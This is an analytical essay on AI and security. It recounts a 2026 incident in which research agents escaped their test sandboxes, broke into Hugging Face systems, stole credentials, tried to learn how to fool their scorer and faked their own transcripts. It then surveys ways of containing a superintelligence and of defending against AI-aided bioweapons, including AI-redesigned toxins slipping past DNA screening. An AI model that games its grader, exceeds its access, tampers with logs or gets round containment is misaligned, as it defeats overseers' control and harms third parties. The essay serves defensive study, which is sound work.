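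The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On their account, the attack was also unnecessary, because within hours of setting up the message board the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They held these answers back because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, although as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

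The agents were misaligned and nobody was controlling them. They weren't trying to ruin anyone, but they still did a lot of damage. OpenAI found that they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, stolen credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

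*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, summarises Hugging Face's fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to the summary, the agents also reached five datasets of test solutions. They could have changed some of Hugging Face's source code, but Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes there and no tampering with the public models that its customers download. I think this reflects the agents' goals more than the limits of their access. An attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users might have used the same access very differently.

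Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on AIs coordinating, as the agents in this attack did. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the group. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. But the agents all had much the same problem to solve, and most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. This doesn't show that AI systems with different goals would cooperate, or that these agents would have cooperated on something much worse than cheating.

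### How people found the attack and what stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that a pattern among them exposed the break-in. The pattern took time to emerge. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of trouble, but nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority or connected them while the attack was at its height.

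The attack ran over a weekend, which didn't help the defenders. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on Saturday 11 July. Its security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, then closed the flaws they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

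It is unclear how much credit the defenders deserve. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut them off, and they don't know why. This fits noze's daily counts, which fell from 7,677 agent actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face ended it, and a defender can't count on that happening again.

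OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack because it didn't know its agents were responsible. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

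Cleaning up took longer. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had trouble accounting for every copy even though it was running the models itself.

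### Warnings that nobody acted on

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents started leaving one another messages in May, and by 26 May they had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the right test and to the agents' message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still didn't grasp the significance of the messages.

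The alarm on 27 June worked as intended. In the 32-step calculation, the chance of stopping the attacker at each step is the chance that an alarm goes off multiplied by the chance that someone responds properly. If each step has a 10% chance of raising an alarm but staff act on only one alarm in five, the chance of stopping the attacker is 2% per step, and the attacker gets through about half the time instead of 3% of the time.

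Further incidents have come out since, and outsiders found some of them first. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Reuters reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe the site. There is no sign that they got in that time. Other outsiders have connected OpenAI's agents to activity on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' part in the RubyGems case only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. Other incidents may well have gone unnoticed.

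An attacker that can alter records would be even harder to notice. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had done extensive research into faking or deleting their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some successful fakery, all of it small-scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different kinds of record. Either way, a defender should keep its logs where the monitored system can't reach them.

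### AI on the defenders' side

AI helped Hugging Face a great deal once the company knew it was under attack. Its staff used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. The agents reconstructed the timeline and listed the stolen credentials in hours, work that would usually have taken days. The attacking agents had disguised much of what they took, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, noze reports. The investigators found the rest by decoding the traffic.

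This work nearly failed because the safeguards on the leading commercial models that Hugging Face tried first blocked its requests. The material contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Open-weight models are usually discussed as an advantage for attackers, but this one allowed the defenders to continue. Hugging Face's staff describe the work in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) and advise other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

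Another response to the same problem is to give defenders special access to AI models. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' security capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was set up to let selected companies and software maintainers use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could. Both programmes are meant to give defenders the head start that Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

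These programmes find flaws much faster than people fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, partly because software makers had only just received the reports. But someone also has to check every report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and send it out, and volunteers do this work for much of the world's free software. Until the fixes are in place, attackers would have good reason to steal the list of flaws.

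DARPA, the American military's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI could also fix flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. A flaw counted as found or patched if any one system managed it, so a single system would probably have done worse.

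On these numbers, the systems repaired about four in five of the flaws they found, which is impressive for fully automatic work, but they left nearly two in five of all the planted flaws open. In the flaw-finding model of the previous section, a defender facing an equally skilled attacker could miss no more than about one flaw in a thousand. The contest is more than a year old and today's models would surely do better, but they would have to improve enormously to meet that standard. Planted flaws may also differ from those that programmers make by accident. Outside a contest, patches also have to reach the computers that need them.

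The AI Now Institute pointed out in July 2026 that attackers can turn defensive AI agents against the people who use them.

### Old equipment and small staffs

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI tools and staff who worked round the clock, and it still lost control of some of its systems over a weekend. Most organisations are in a weaker position. Some run equipment whose maker stopped writing updates years ago or has gone out of business. Others can get updates but can't easily install them, because restarting a machine would stop a pump or close a hospital ward. Many don't have a complete list of the computers they own, so they can't tell whether a newly announced flaw affects them.

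Better AI doesn't remove these obstacles. A program that finds 500 flaws in a water company's systems is of limited use if the company has only one technician to fix them. AISI recommends that organisations install updates, limit who can access what, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. These measures would help against many attacks, but the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone describe don't have the staff to carry them out.

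Moving small organisations onto services that a larger company runs might help more, because the larger company can install a fix once for thousands of customers. But a successful attack on that company reaches all of them. Moving to these services also doesn't protect equipment that has to sit in the pumping station.

Poor security also harms people outside the organisation. In July, the agents used another customer's unprotected application, on a separate cloud service, as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. A rogue AI could pick the worst-defended machines in the world to hide on or launch attacks from. Few of these would be powerful enough to run a frontier model, which needs expensive specialised chips, but they could relay the AI's messages and store the data it stole.

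### From today's agents to a superintelligence

The systems attacked in the July incident seem to have been less secure than OpenAI suggests when it says the incident showed agents successfully attacking "hardened production environments". According to noze, the break-in became serious because of three ordinary mistakes in how Hugging Face had set up its accounts and keys, one of which gave a shared account far more power than it needed. Many other organisations have made similar mistakes. The agents did find previously unknown flaws, but better management of accounts and keys would have made those flaws much less useful to them.

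OpenAI also notes that the agents were running without the safeguards it applies to its products. In its early experiments, the normal instructions and tools cut the models' tendency to break into systems by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about customers' ordinary use of AI products, but it doesn't help against someone who runs an open-weight model without safeguards, or against an AI that has escaped the set-up restraining it.

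Today's agents also make mistakes as attackers. They crashed the service they depended on, which led OpenAI to discover one of their break-ins. They left thousands of traces for investigators, and they spent days attacking another company to get around a check that apparently didn't exist. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still regards the incident as a major warning shot, and writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one we get.

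If 700 clumsy agents can gain administrator access to a company's systems, a more capable attacker presumably can too, but a company that catches those agents may not catch a superintelligence. Hugging Face detected the agents because their activity was conspicuous, and could investigate them because they left records. A superintelligence might use flaws that no defender's tools can find, move slowly enough to look like normal traffic, and wait until it had access to thousands of organisations before doing anything harmful. None of the tests or incidents of 2026 involved an attacker like that.

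They also don't prove that such an attacker would always win. Even a very clever attacker can't exploit a flaw that isn't there or send data over a connection that doesn't exist. But defenders are often wrong about which flaws and connections exist. OpenAI thought it had sealed its agents off from the internet and from one another, but it had overlooked what they could do with a service for installing software. It has since removed that service from the environment and put separate barriers around each agent's machine and the wider network, so an agent has to defeat both. This should make another escape much harder for agents like those in July. To contain a superintelligence, the barriers would have to be free of mistakes that people can't see, which is why some researchers put more hope in mathematical proof and physical separation than in better monitoring.

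## Are there safeguards that no level of intelligence could defeat?

There are probably a few, though they protect narrow things such as a message, a key or a switch. Two RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, argue for building on them in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025). A superintelligence would still have to obey physics, the mathematics of computation, and information theory, which deals with how much a signal can carry or reveal. Engineers can base safeguards on those limits. An AI that can't break such a safeguard has to find a way around it, for example by persuading someone to give it access, and the attempt might fail or expose it.

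Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this a hypothesis and want other researchers to test it. They hope to make attacks slower, more resource-intensive and easier to notice, so that people have time to respond, but they don't expect perfect containment. If this approach worked against a superintelligence, the claim that only another superintelligence could stop one would be too strong.

### What intelligence can't do

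The hypothesis builds on earlier RAND work by Geist and Moon, who proposed a framework for identifying such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw on limits to computation, information and what anyone can do to the physical world.

People can believe in such limits without doubting that superintelligence is possible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), think AI is unlikely to stop near human intelligence. They picture a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem, but conclude that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

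One example is the limit on predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Better measurement postpones this, but AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that some uncertainty at the atomic scale is impossible to remove. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more exact extend the forecast by only about ten days. So however intelligent an AI is, it takes a risk if its plan depends on a long chain of events going as predicted. It can reduce that risk by adjusting its plan as events unfold, if it can observe them.

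Computation has limits too. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponentially improving machines will meet problems they can't solve well. He concedes that much of the theory concerns worst cases, and that AI often finds good enough answers to problems whose worst cases are intractable. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, denying that complexity theory tells us anything practical about the bounds on AI. That seems too strong, since cryptographers rely on hard problems. But they have to choose problems that are hard in nearly every instance, because a code that is hard to break only in the worst case offers little protection.

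Many limits are also too loose to protect anyone, because a limit helps the defender only if the attack would have to exceed it. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, but missiles can hit their targets at far lower speeds.

### Keeping a secret

Vermeer and Heitzenrater work through an example in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan starts by finding stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. The defenders respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment, switching to encryption designed to resist quantum computers and finally using a one-time pad.

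A one-time pad is a string of random digits as long as the message. Alice adds each digit of the pad to a digit of the message, and Bob subtracts the same digits to recover it. If AIvan intercepts a coded four-letter message, one possible pad turns it into HOLD and another, equally likely, turns it into FIRE. No matter how intelligent AIvan is, trying every pad reveals only the message's length, because the coded text contains no other information about the message.

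The pad has to be truly random and secret, and Alice and Bob must use it only once. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of their traffic. Someone also has to carry the pad to Bob, so the method suits a few vital messages better than all internet traffic.

Ordinary encryption reuses a short key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information in a conventional computer. Even if a machine as cold as outer space spent only that minimum on each key, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun will give off roughly 10^44 joules in its lifetime. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, though still about 10^38.

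That calculation assumes that the attacker has to search through the keys. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and recent events make this a concern. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture on which hundreds of studies rely. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which one sets many switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. It says that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the time needed by OpenAI's method grows more slowly than exponentially.

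The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result wouldn't directly break existing encryption. But if the result holds up, AI will have disproved a limit on computation that many experts had relied on for a quarter of a century. A defender planning for a superintelligence should therefore trust a one-time pad, whose secrecy has been proved, more than a cipher that nobody has broken yet.

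### Walls, metal boxes and narrow pipes

An air gap physically separates a computer from every network. It works because data needs something to carry it, such as a cable, a radio wave or a person with a memory stick. The gap fails if the defender overlooks a carrier. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel passed data between two unconnected computers, placed side by side, by making one heat up so that the other detected the change with its own temperature sensors. Both machines had to be infected beforehand, and the link carried only about eight bits an hour, but at that rate it could leak a 256-bit key in 32 hours.

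Metal shielding weakens radio signals by absorbing and reflecting electromagnetic waves, and a good shielded room can cut their power by a factor of ten billion. It works less well at low frequencies. In copper, a signal at a billion cycles per second fades to about a third of its strength every two thousandths of a millimetre, while one at mains frequency takes about nine millimetres to fade as much. Information could also get out through the room's door, its power supply or the people who usually need to be inside.

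If a machine has to communicate, the defender can restrict its bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass per second. Suppose an AI's files take up a terabyte and its only connection carries 10,000 bits per second. Copying itself out would take 25 years, unless it could build a much smaller version. But the genome of a coronavirus, about 30,000 letters at two bits each, would pass in six seconds. A bandwidth limit can therefore stop an AI from escaping but not from sending out a dangerous recipe or a persuasive letter.

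### Persuading the gatekeepers

An AI that can't break a security system can try to persuade the people who have access to it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat humans as a side channel, a way to bypass a security system without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and may expose the AI. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action.

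Mathematics can enforce a requirement that several people cooperate to unlock a system. Suppose the secret code is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of two people gets one point on the line. Together they can draw the line and read off the code. One point alone doesn't narrow down the code, because a line can be drawn from it to any height on the axis. With more complicated curves, the designer can require any number of people. An AI that has won over all but one of the required people still knows nothing about the code.

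The following figures are an illustration, since nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Suppose that each gatekeeper gives in with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that five all give in is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the AI finds an approach that works on everyone, such as a convincing fake emergency. The chance of getting past all five becomes

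0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^5 ≈ 10.2%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the AI gets through |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 30% |
| Five, who must all agree | 0.24% |
| Eight, of whom any five are enough | 5.8% |
| Five, who must all agree, with a 10% chance of a universal approach | 10.2% |
| Ten, who must all agree, with the same 10% chance | 10.0% |

Adding gatekeepers hardly helps in the last two rows, because the universal approach gets past any number of them. It would help more to choose gatekeepers who differ from one another, for example in their countries, loyalties and sources of news, so that one lie is less likely to fool them all. An organisation that lets any five of eight people act can still work when someone is ill, but it also gives the AI more combinations to try, as the third row shows.

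A patient AI could also approach a hundred separate groups of five. Without any universal approach, it would have about a 22% chance of succeeding with at least one. In practice it would probably do worse, because nearly every attempt would leave somebody who had refused and could raise the alarm. This is the strongest part of the RAND argument, but it depends on people reporting strange requests and on someone listening. OpenAI's staff, for example, had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and didn't act on them.

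There is little evidence about the 0.3 figure. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in five private text conversations, and the person playing his guard agreed to release him in three. We can't infer from five games with volunteers how the officers of a nuclear submarine would behave, and a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky.

### Testing the objections

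Critics of the RAND paper reply that ordinary people have already beaten these safeguards. Stuxnet got into an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. But it got in on removable drives, which people regularly used there, so the plant wasn't completely isolated. The air gap also made the attack harder. Stuxnet's makers couldn't steer it from outside, so they had to learn a great deal about the plant's equipment in advance and build every decision into the program. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim that physical limits force attackers to use harder methods. It also shows that a determined government can succeed with those methods, and a superintelligence would probably find more of them.

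Cryptography has a similar weakness. Attackers seldom break a good cipher, because they can steal the key or trick its owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and misconfigured accounts. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this, so they want keys kept offline and split between people. Few organisations do this now, so encryption gives much less protection in practice than it does in theory.

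The objection that there is too much to protect is harder to answer. An AI might need to kill only 1% of the population to frighten the rest into obeying it, and it could use nuclear weapons, chemical plants, poisoned water or hijacked cars. If defenders harden 10,000 sites until each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, about ten will still fail every year. A country can cope with losing ten electricity substations, but if each site held a deadly pathogen, one failure might be too many.

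So it makes sense to begin with a short list of things that could kill millions and destroy the ones nobody needs, though even that takes years. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which covers what safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence, reports a common finding that societies must develop the tools they need for a crisis long before it begins.

The most serious objection is that an AI could discover new science. Even if AIvan discovers new physics, the defenders still have the one-time pad, because no discovery about the world changes the arithmetic that makes it secure, although new physics might help AIvan steal the pad. But an AI that wants to kill people doesn't need to read Alice's message. It might design a weapon that nobody has thought of, and a perfectly secure message or launch code wouldn't protect people from it. Genewein and colleagues think it far from certain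 that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with tiny robots, but that uncertainty isn't a safeguard. The RAND argument works for protecting particular secrets and controls, but it doesn't extend to every way an AI could hurt people.

### What a mathematical proof guarantees

The laws of computation also constrain defenders. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that containment is impossible in principle because no procedure can correctly predict what every possible program will do. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* similarly argues that people can't achieve complete control, by which she means predicting everything an AI does and having it meet every safety requirement.

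Defenders can often secure a system without predicting what an AI will do. To keep an AI out of the computer that controls a valve, engineers need to know how that computer will respond to anything the AI sends it, and they can choose a program simple enough for that. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a stated specification. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, including any that a superintelligence might think of.

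The standard example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that about 8,700 lines of seL4's code behave as specified, which rules out entire classes of flaws that attackers commonly exploit. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, has about 40 million lines, so verifying it at the same rate would take around 90,000 person-years.

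DARPA tried the method on a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems. Engineers used seL4 to separate the helicopter's critical software from less trusted parts. In 2015, DARPA gave professional hackers control of the camera software and six weeks to break into the rest of the helicopter. They could crash the camera software but couldn't get any further. The hackers were human, but no attacker, however skilled, should be able to cross that boundary if the proof is right and its assumptions are true.

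The weakness of the seL4 proof is that it assumes the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that use the timing of ordinary processors to read supposedly protected memory. Researchers had already found that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change data in the next row. Neither discovery made the seL4 proof wrong, since it had never covered such effects. But an attacker can exploit physical effects that the proof leaves out, and a superintelligence might discover others that nobody has thought to include.

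### Extending proof to AI and the physical world

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI programs should have to come with proofs that they meet human requirements, and that hardware should refuse to run programs without them. Their proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A short, simple program can check each step of a proof that no human could have written. People could therefore ask an AI they don't trust to supply both the program and its proof. No matter how intelligent the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, although it might exploit a bug in the checker.

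*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three components needed to guarantee that an AI is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification within that model. The verifier may establish only that the probability of harm stays below some figure.

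The world model and the specification are much harder to write for a city or a human body than for a kernel. For a machine that makes DNA to order, engineers could prove that the software rejects every sequence on a list of known dangers. They couldn't prove that it rejects every dangerous sequence, because nobody can write a formula for determining from the letters alone whether a new sequence will make people ill. If the proof relied on a poor formula, it would still be valid, but the machine might make DNA for a plague. A better model would help, but chaos and ignorance about biology limit how accurate it can be.

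This objection is strongest against the hope of proving that a general-purpose AI is safe in everything it does. It is much weaker against proofs about a lock, a pump controller or a program that checks signatures, because engineers can describe exactly how these should behave.

### AI that writes proofs

Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In July 2025, Harmonic announced that its AI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested language models on a task closer to what defenders need, which was to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean. Most of these programs were tiny compared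 with an operating system kernel.

By late 2026, AI systems were producing research-level proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts OpenAI generated in one batch, many of them with Lean proofs. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, a verification that costs $10 million in computing today would cost about $10,000 in five years. That could make it affordable to replace much of the world's most critical software with verified versions, although someone would still have to install them.

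Meanwhile, the old software has many security flaws. Genewein and colleagues also cite work in which OpenAI's AI found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, each of which could let an ordinary user take over the machine. Repairing them is useful, but only a proof can show that no others remain.

The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis shows what human checkers still have to do. Both companies say they checked their proofs in Lean, but no person had yet worked through all the material, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Root.cz reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker result than the written paper claims, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. That gap is harmless here, but in a proof about a missile launcher, a similar gap between what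 the computer checked and what people believed it had checked could be disastrous, and a malicious AI that wrote the proof might put one there on purpose. Someone trustworthy therefore has to read the specification, and the main one for seL4 is nearly 5,000 lines long.

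## Can people be protected against engineered diseases made with AI?

People can be partly protected. Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps should work against almost any disease that spreads through the air, even a new one, but people need to have them before the disease starts spreading. Vaccines and drugs take longer, because someone first has to work out what is making people ill.

People often describe disease as the most practical way for an AI to kill very large numbers of people because, unlike a bomb, an infection can spread from person to person. An AI without robots or factories would need only a design and someone with a laboratory, whom it could hire or deceive. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* points out that preparations are also harder to spot than a nuclear programme, because they can happen in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment.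 However, a rogue AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to hold back.

### How much AI helps an attacker

The largest public experiment on this question found no clear benefit to beginners from using AI. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. About half of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

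On the study's main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful.

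So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants also used the models poorly. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

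Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models have improved since mid-2025 and will keep improving. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. But it tested AI as an assistant to people who often didn't know what to ask. It didn't test how well a malicious AI could carry out its own plan by picking a trained biologist as its helper, giving instructions without being asked and checking every result.

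Results from written tests are more worrying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons, although neither company had definitive evidence of this. Google DeepMind also added safeguards after one of its models set off an early warning in the company's own tests.

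In June 2026 the heads of all three companies signed an open letter about synthetic DNA. They warned of "a real possibility" that attackers' lack of knowledge, which has held them back, will "meaningfully erode", according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Anthropic also let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, review the unredacted chemical and biological section of its February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls this the first outside review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

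A company that can't rule out a danger hasn't measured it. Governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret, and researchers test harmless substitutes because testing the real thing could break weapons treaties. Specialists also disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or people who are already skilled. Safeguards on the leading chatbots may matter less than they seem to, because some biological work uses specialised AI tools instead. A survey of 375 of these tools found only 3% had any safeguards.

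### Four layers of defence

Some defences work only if someone already knows what the agent is, meaning the virus, bacterium or toxin that makes people ill.

| Defence | When it acts | Does it work against an unknown agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Before anyone makes the agent | Only if the agent resembles a known one |
| Sequencing wastewater and patient samples | Once some people carry the agent | Yes, if it has ordinary genetic material |
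| Respirators and clean air | When people would breathe the agent in | Yes |
| Vaccines and drugs | After scientists have studied the agent | Mostly not, apart from a few broad-acting drugs |

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. The checks cost money, so a careful supplier can lose business to a careless one.

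AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its structure stays much the same. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes computer simulations in which most toxins redesigned this way might have got past the screening tools then in use. The researchers spent ten months working on a fix with others in the field before publishing. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the tools then caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that computer models rated most likely to work. Garcia de Jesus points out in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear whether the 3% that the tools missed would have done any harm.

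The value of 97% detection depends on what happens after a match. Suppose each order has an independent 3% chance of going undetected. If the authorities follow up the first match and catch the attacker, the attacker fails 97 times in 100. If nobody follows up, the attacker can keep ordering and will succeed after about 33 attempts on average.

The United States now requires follow-up in part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* details the policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA). The screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop synthesisers,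 which make DNA in the laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make misuse harder but worries about attackers who order pieces of DNA too short to need screening, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out machines laboratories already own, and that people can alter an organism's DNA without ordering a synthetic version. Congress could extend screening to every American supplier, as the June letter proposed. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists DNA manufacturers among the signatories.

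Other countries would still need their own rules, though Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to give foreign suppliers a reason to screen. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still fall short of that, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it hard for attackers to find out which ones.

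Screening will probably weaken as AI gets better at biology. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free screening system that could keep the best-known pandemic agents out of most people's hands for many years, but predicts that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. One response is to screen for what a sequence could do, even if it doesn't resemble a known threat. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case. A superintelligence might still understand biology well enough to design something the screening software wouldn't detect.

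### Detecting an outbreak early

If someone releases an engineered agent, defenders have to notice it. Metagenomic sequencing can detect an agent that nobody was looking for because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, while an ordinary laboratory test detects one particular germ. Sewage contains traces from everyone in a city, but any one agent makes up a tiny part of it. A swab from a patient contains far more of the agent, but it is taken only after someone feels ill and sees a doctor.

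Whether a sewage-monitoring programme detects a new virus depends largely on how many samples it takes and how many genetic fragments it reads from each. Suppose one genetic fragment in 100 million in a city's sewage comes from a new virus. A laboratory that reads 10 million fragments has about a 10% chance of seeing the virus. If it reads a billion, it can expect to see ten fragments from the virus.

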